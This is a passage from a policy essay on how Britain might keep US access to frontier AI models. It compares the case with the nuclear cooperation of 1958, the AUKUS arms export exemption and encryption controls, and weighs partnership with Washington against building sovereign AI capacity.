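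The United States took a different approach to conventional arms. American companies normally need State Department approval to export military equipment or technical data. In December 2023 Congress offered Britain and Australia an exemption if they controlled American military technology about as strictly as the United States does and gave American exporters a similar exemption from their own rules. In April 2024 the State Department found that neither country yet qualified. Australia passed a law making it a crime to share controlled technology with most foreigners without a permit, and Britain issued a general licence for exports to its two partners. The department certified both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

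Congress did not require Britain or Australia to show that it could design advanced weapons. Australia buys many of its most advanced weapons abroad, yet it qualified for the exemption on the same day as Britain. Canada has had a similar exemption for decades.

Those who favour the capability argument can reply that this exemption mostly removes paperwork from trade that Washington would have approved anyway. It applies only among approved users, and the State Department excludes a long list of technologies, including much missile technology. The United States might still insist on something like the 1958 rule for the technologies it guards most closely.

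Which precedent applies to AI therefore depends on what Britain is asking for. The public version of Fable 5 is a commercial product, so the arms exemption is the better guide to who may buy it. A model's weights are closer to a warhead design, and a version without safeguards is too, though to a lesser degree. The arms exemption did not help Britain in June 2026, because the Commerce Department was using separate regulations that cover civilian goods with military uses.

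If Congress wrote a capability test for AI, it would have to decide what counts as "substantial progress". The phrase was vague in 1958 too, but it was clear whether a country had exploded a bomb. AI has no equivalent event. Money and computing power are possible measures, but Britain does badly on both. CNAS's *With a New ‘Tech Special Relationship’* (2025) puts Britain's share of the world's AI computing power at 3%, against 75% for the United States.

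| Possible test | How Britain would do | Problem with the test |
|---|---|---|
| A home-grown model at the frontier | Fail | A country could pass in spring and fail by autumn |
| A model within a year of the frontier | Probably fail, unless it adapted someone else's | Anyone can download Chinese models that would pass |
| A large share of world computing power | Fail | Data centres in a country may belong to foreign companies |
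| Proven skill at testing advanced models | Pass | The skill depends on having access already |
| Strict laws on who can use a model and pass it on | Could pass by legislating | Measures trustworthiness, not capability |

A simple capability test would also pick out the wrong country. In 1958 Britain was the only ally that could pass, and the Soviet Union was never going to be eligible. Today China has the closest rivals to the leading American models, and no other country is obviously next. Congress would have to add an alliance condition to the test, and it could just as well name the eligible allies instead.

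Building a frontier model might even make American cooperation less likely. Britain's hydrogen bomb took no sales from an American company, but a British model good enough to qualify Britain for cooperation would compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's for customers. Softening the effect of a cutoff is a better reason for Britain to build one than the hope that Washington would reward it.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

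Some writers doubt that nuclear history is much of a guide to AI. In War on the Rocks, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons accepts the comparison as a warning against giving one person enormous power. But she thinks it fails because voters choose the president who can order a nuclear launch, and Congress can remove him, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. The US government also guards its nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely.

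A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, argues that governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI. It also questions how well the nuclear rules worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. The article treats history as a starting point for AI policy and warns against using it as a template.

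These criticisms are mainly about controlling a dangerous technology worldwide. They matter less to the narrower question of whether one government keeps its promises to another, since Congress can override a president's agreement on AI as easily as it could on uranium. But the private ownership and wide distribution of AI change Britain's position.

Under the McMahon Act the American government owned the plants, the material and the secrets, so Britain had to persuade only Washington. Now it needs a company to agree as well. But the company may argue on Britain's side, because it has a financial reason to want foreigners to have its products, which very few people in the American atomic programme of 1946 had. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company complied but said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House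 lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Using a model is also very different from knowing how to make one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights stay in the United States while companies sell access to the model's capabilities worldwide. A British engineer who had learned how a plutonium plant worked could use that knowledge for the rest of his career, whereas a British hospital that used Fable 5 learned almost nothing about building a model and had nothing left when Anthropic switched it off. The United States therefore takes a smaller risk by sharing access to models, but can cut Britain off from them much faster than it could from Trident.

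Export control law does not fit this kind of sharing well. It deals with handing an identifiable thing to someone, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether that thing is the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself when a customer sends a question to a computer in America. He also mentions a single-source report that officials acted in June partly because they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Even ordinary use may transfer some capability, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers (distillation).

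A model's weights are far easier to copy than a bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Whoever steals the weights has the whole capability and needs only enough computers to run it, whereas someone who stole a bomb design in 1946 still had to build the plants to produce the fissile material. An American company is therefore very unlikely to leave a copy of its weights in Britain, although such a copy would be Britain's best protection against a cutoff.

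Congress had no atomic exports to lose in 1946, but American AI companies now earn a lot from foreign customers, and the Trump administration wants them to earn more. Kerry points out that the administration's own strategy is to spread American AI around the world, and that the June order gave other governments a reason to look elsewhere. He counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own.

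Encryption may be a closer precedent than nuclear weapons. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, and in 2000 it relaxed most controls after companies complained of losing business to foreign rivals. The opinion article *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) likewise argues that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

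Commercial interest protects paying customers' access much better than it protects UK AISI's, because no company sells the versions without safeguards that the institute tests. The September request affected access to those versions, and nobody reported that British subscribers lost anything.

Finally, AI develops much faster than nuclear weapons did. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview by April 2026, Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so the first two were each the newest of their line for only two or three months. If American officials took their full 30 days to examine a model first, they would use up between a third and a half of that time. This speed also makes a long cutoff less damaging in one way, because open models reach the level of today's closed ones within months, whereas Britain in 1950 had no openly available substitute for American bomb designs.

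### If Congress limited frontier models to Americans

Suppose an AI agent badly damages an American power grid, and within weeks Congress limits the most capable models to US persons. In export law, that mainly means citizens, permanent residents and American companies. Anthropic can now ask users for their nationality, so it might cut off only foreigners, unlike in June.

Britain would have the best chance of an exemption while Congress was still drafting the bill. The British embassy hardly lobbied Congress in 1946. This time it would need to ask at once and find Americans who had their own reasons to want the exemption. The companies would lobby hardest, but the Defense Department might have more influence after a security scare. In September 2026 the two governments announced a partnership on military AI, intended partly to help their forces operate together. A ban that stopped British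 officers from using the same models as their American counterparts would undermine that partnership.

Past friendship would probably count for little by itself, and Britain could not claim to have a frontier model. Its strongest case would resemble the one that worked for the arms exemption. It could offer to:

- check the identity of everyone who used the models in Britain
- make it a crime to pass on access, or to train another model on the answers
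- hold its data centres and laboratories to American security standards
- give CAISI its own test results, including those on non-American models.

Britain would do well to pass these laws before any ban. The three countries announced AUKUS more than two years before Congress passed the statute behind the arms exemption, and the exemption came into force more than eight months after that. By the time an AI exemption arrived at that pace, open models would have caught up with the ones Britain had lost, and American companies would have released several newer ones.

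Congress would also be unlikely to exempt the whole UK at once. In June the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were vetted American ones that defend critical infrastructure. By analogy, UK AISI and the armed forces might be exempted first, power and telephone companies later, and ordinary businesses last or not at all.

In return for the exemption, a law on AI would surely limit what Britain could pass to other countries, as the MDA does. British firms might have to keep French or Indian employees away from the models. A British government that enforced those rules would find it awkward to ask France or India to join it in building an alternative.

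### Partnership or alternatives

This conflict divides people who write about British AI policy, though few want to rely on one course alone. The CNAS article, published as the Technology Prosperity Deal was being signed, welcomed a new "tech special relationship" but also called for bold action at home. Council on Geostrategy's *Burden sharing* argues that Britain and America face a growing crisis on several fronts from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and takes their past partnership and AUKUS as models. It is about defence, but history gives some support to its reasoning. A shared enemy did more than any document to bring the two countries together in 1940 and again after Sputnik. Personal ties have also helped, and Narayan's lobbying may have ended the September request.

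Their opponents can point to June, when Britain asked for special treatment and did not get it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says British governments have expected closeness to Washington to guarantee access to markets and frontier technology, and that a strategy based on this alone looks "less sensible with every passing day". The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports a warning from the House of Commons science committee that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026) reports that the trade body UKAI asked for a unified plan for AI sovereignty in the autumn budget.

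Phil Tinline takes a more hopeful view for Chatham House. He argues that accepting the most advanced defence technology from the United States weakens Britain's sovereignty, but that Britain can develop AI and other advanced technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance (Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*). The nuclear record partly supports him, since Britain built its own warheads and kept the alliance. His claim is more convincing for military systems than for general-purpose models. A drone that has to recognise a tank does not need a frontier model, and Britain already plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Building general-purpose models that match those of the leading laboratories would be harder.

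Other writers want Britain to work with countries in a similar position. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to help other middle powers cooperate. *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors that Key describes, goes further and argues that only a coalition could keep enough leverage to avoid a lockout. It also predicts that Washington will rank its allies, with Britain in the top group because of its intelligence ties and most of Europe below. If that is right, Britain has less to gain from a coalition than its partners do, and they might doubt its commitment. De Gaulle had such doubts when he vetoed Britain's entry to the European Economic Community after Nassau.

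Burnham's government is trying to do both. It wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on global standards and plans to make them the main subject of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", so this could annoy the US government, whose goodwill UK AISI depends on.

The political scientist Henry Farrell told PoliticsHome that smaller powers should build some redundancy where they can and, if they lack a big stick, look for "at least a medium-sized cudgel". Britain would find redundancy easier to get than leverage. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, doubts that the country can match the largest laboratories' funding and proposes smaller models that it would own, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to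 develop its own AI*. He also warns against relying on Chinese systems, which include the strongest models that Britain could download today. A British model running on British computers might be a year behind the frontier, but hospitals and ministries could keep using it after an American cutoff.
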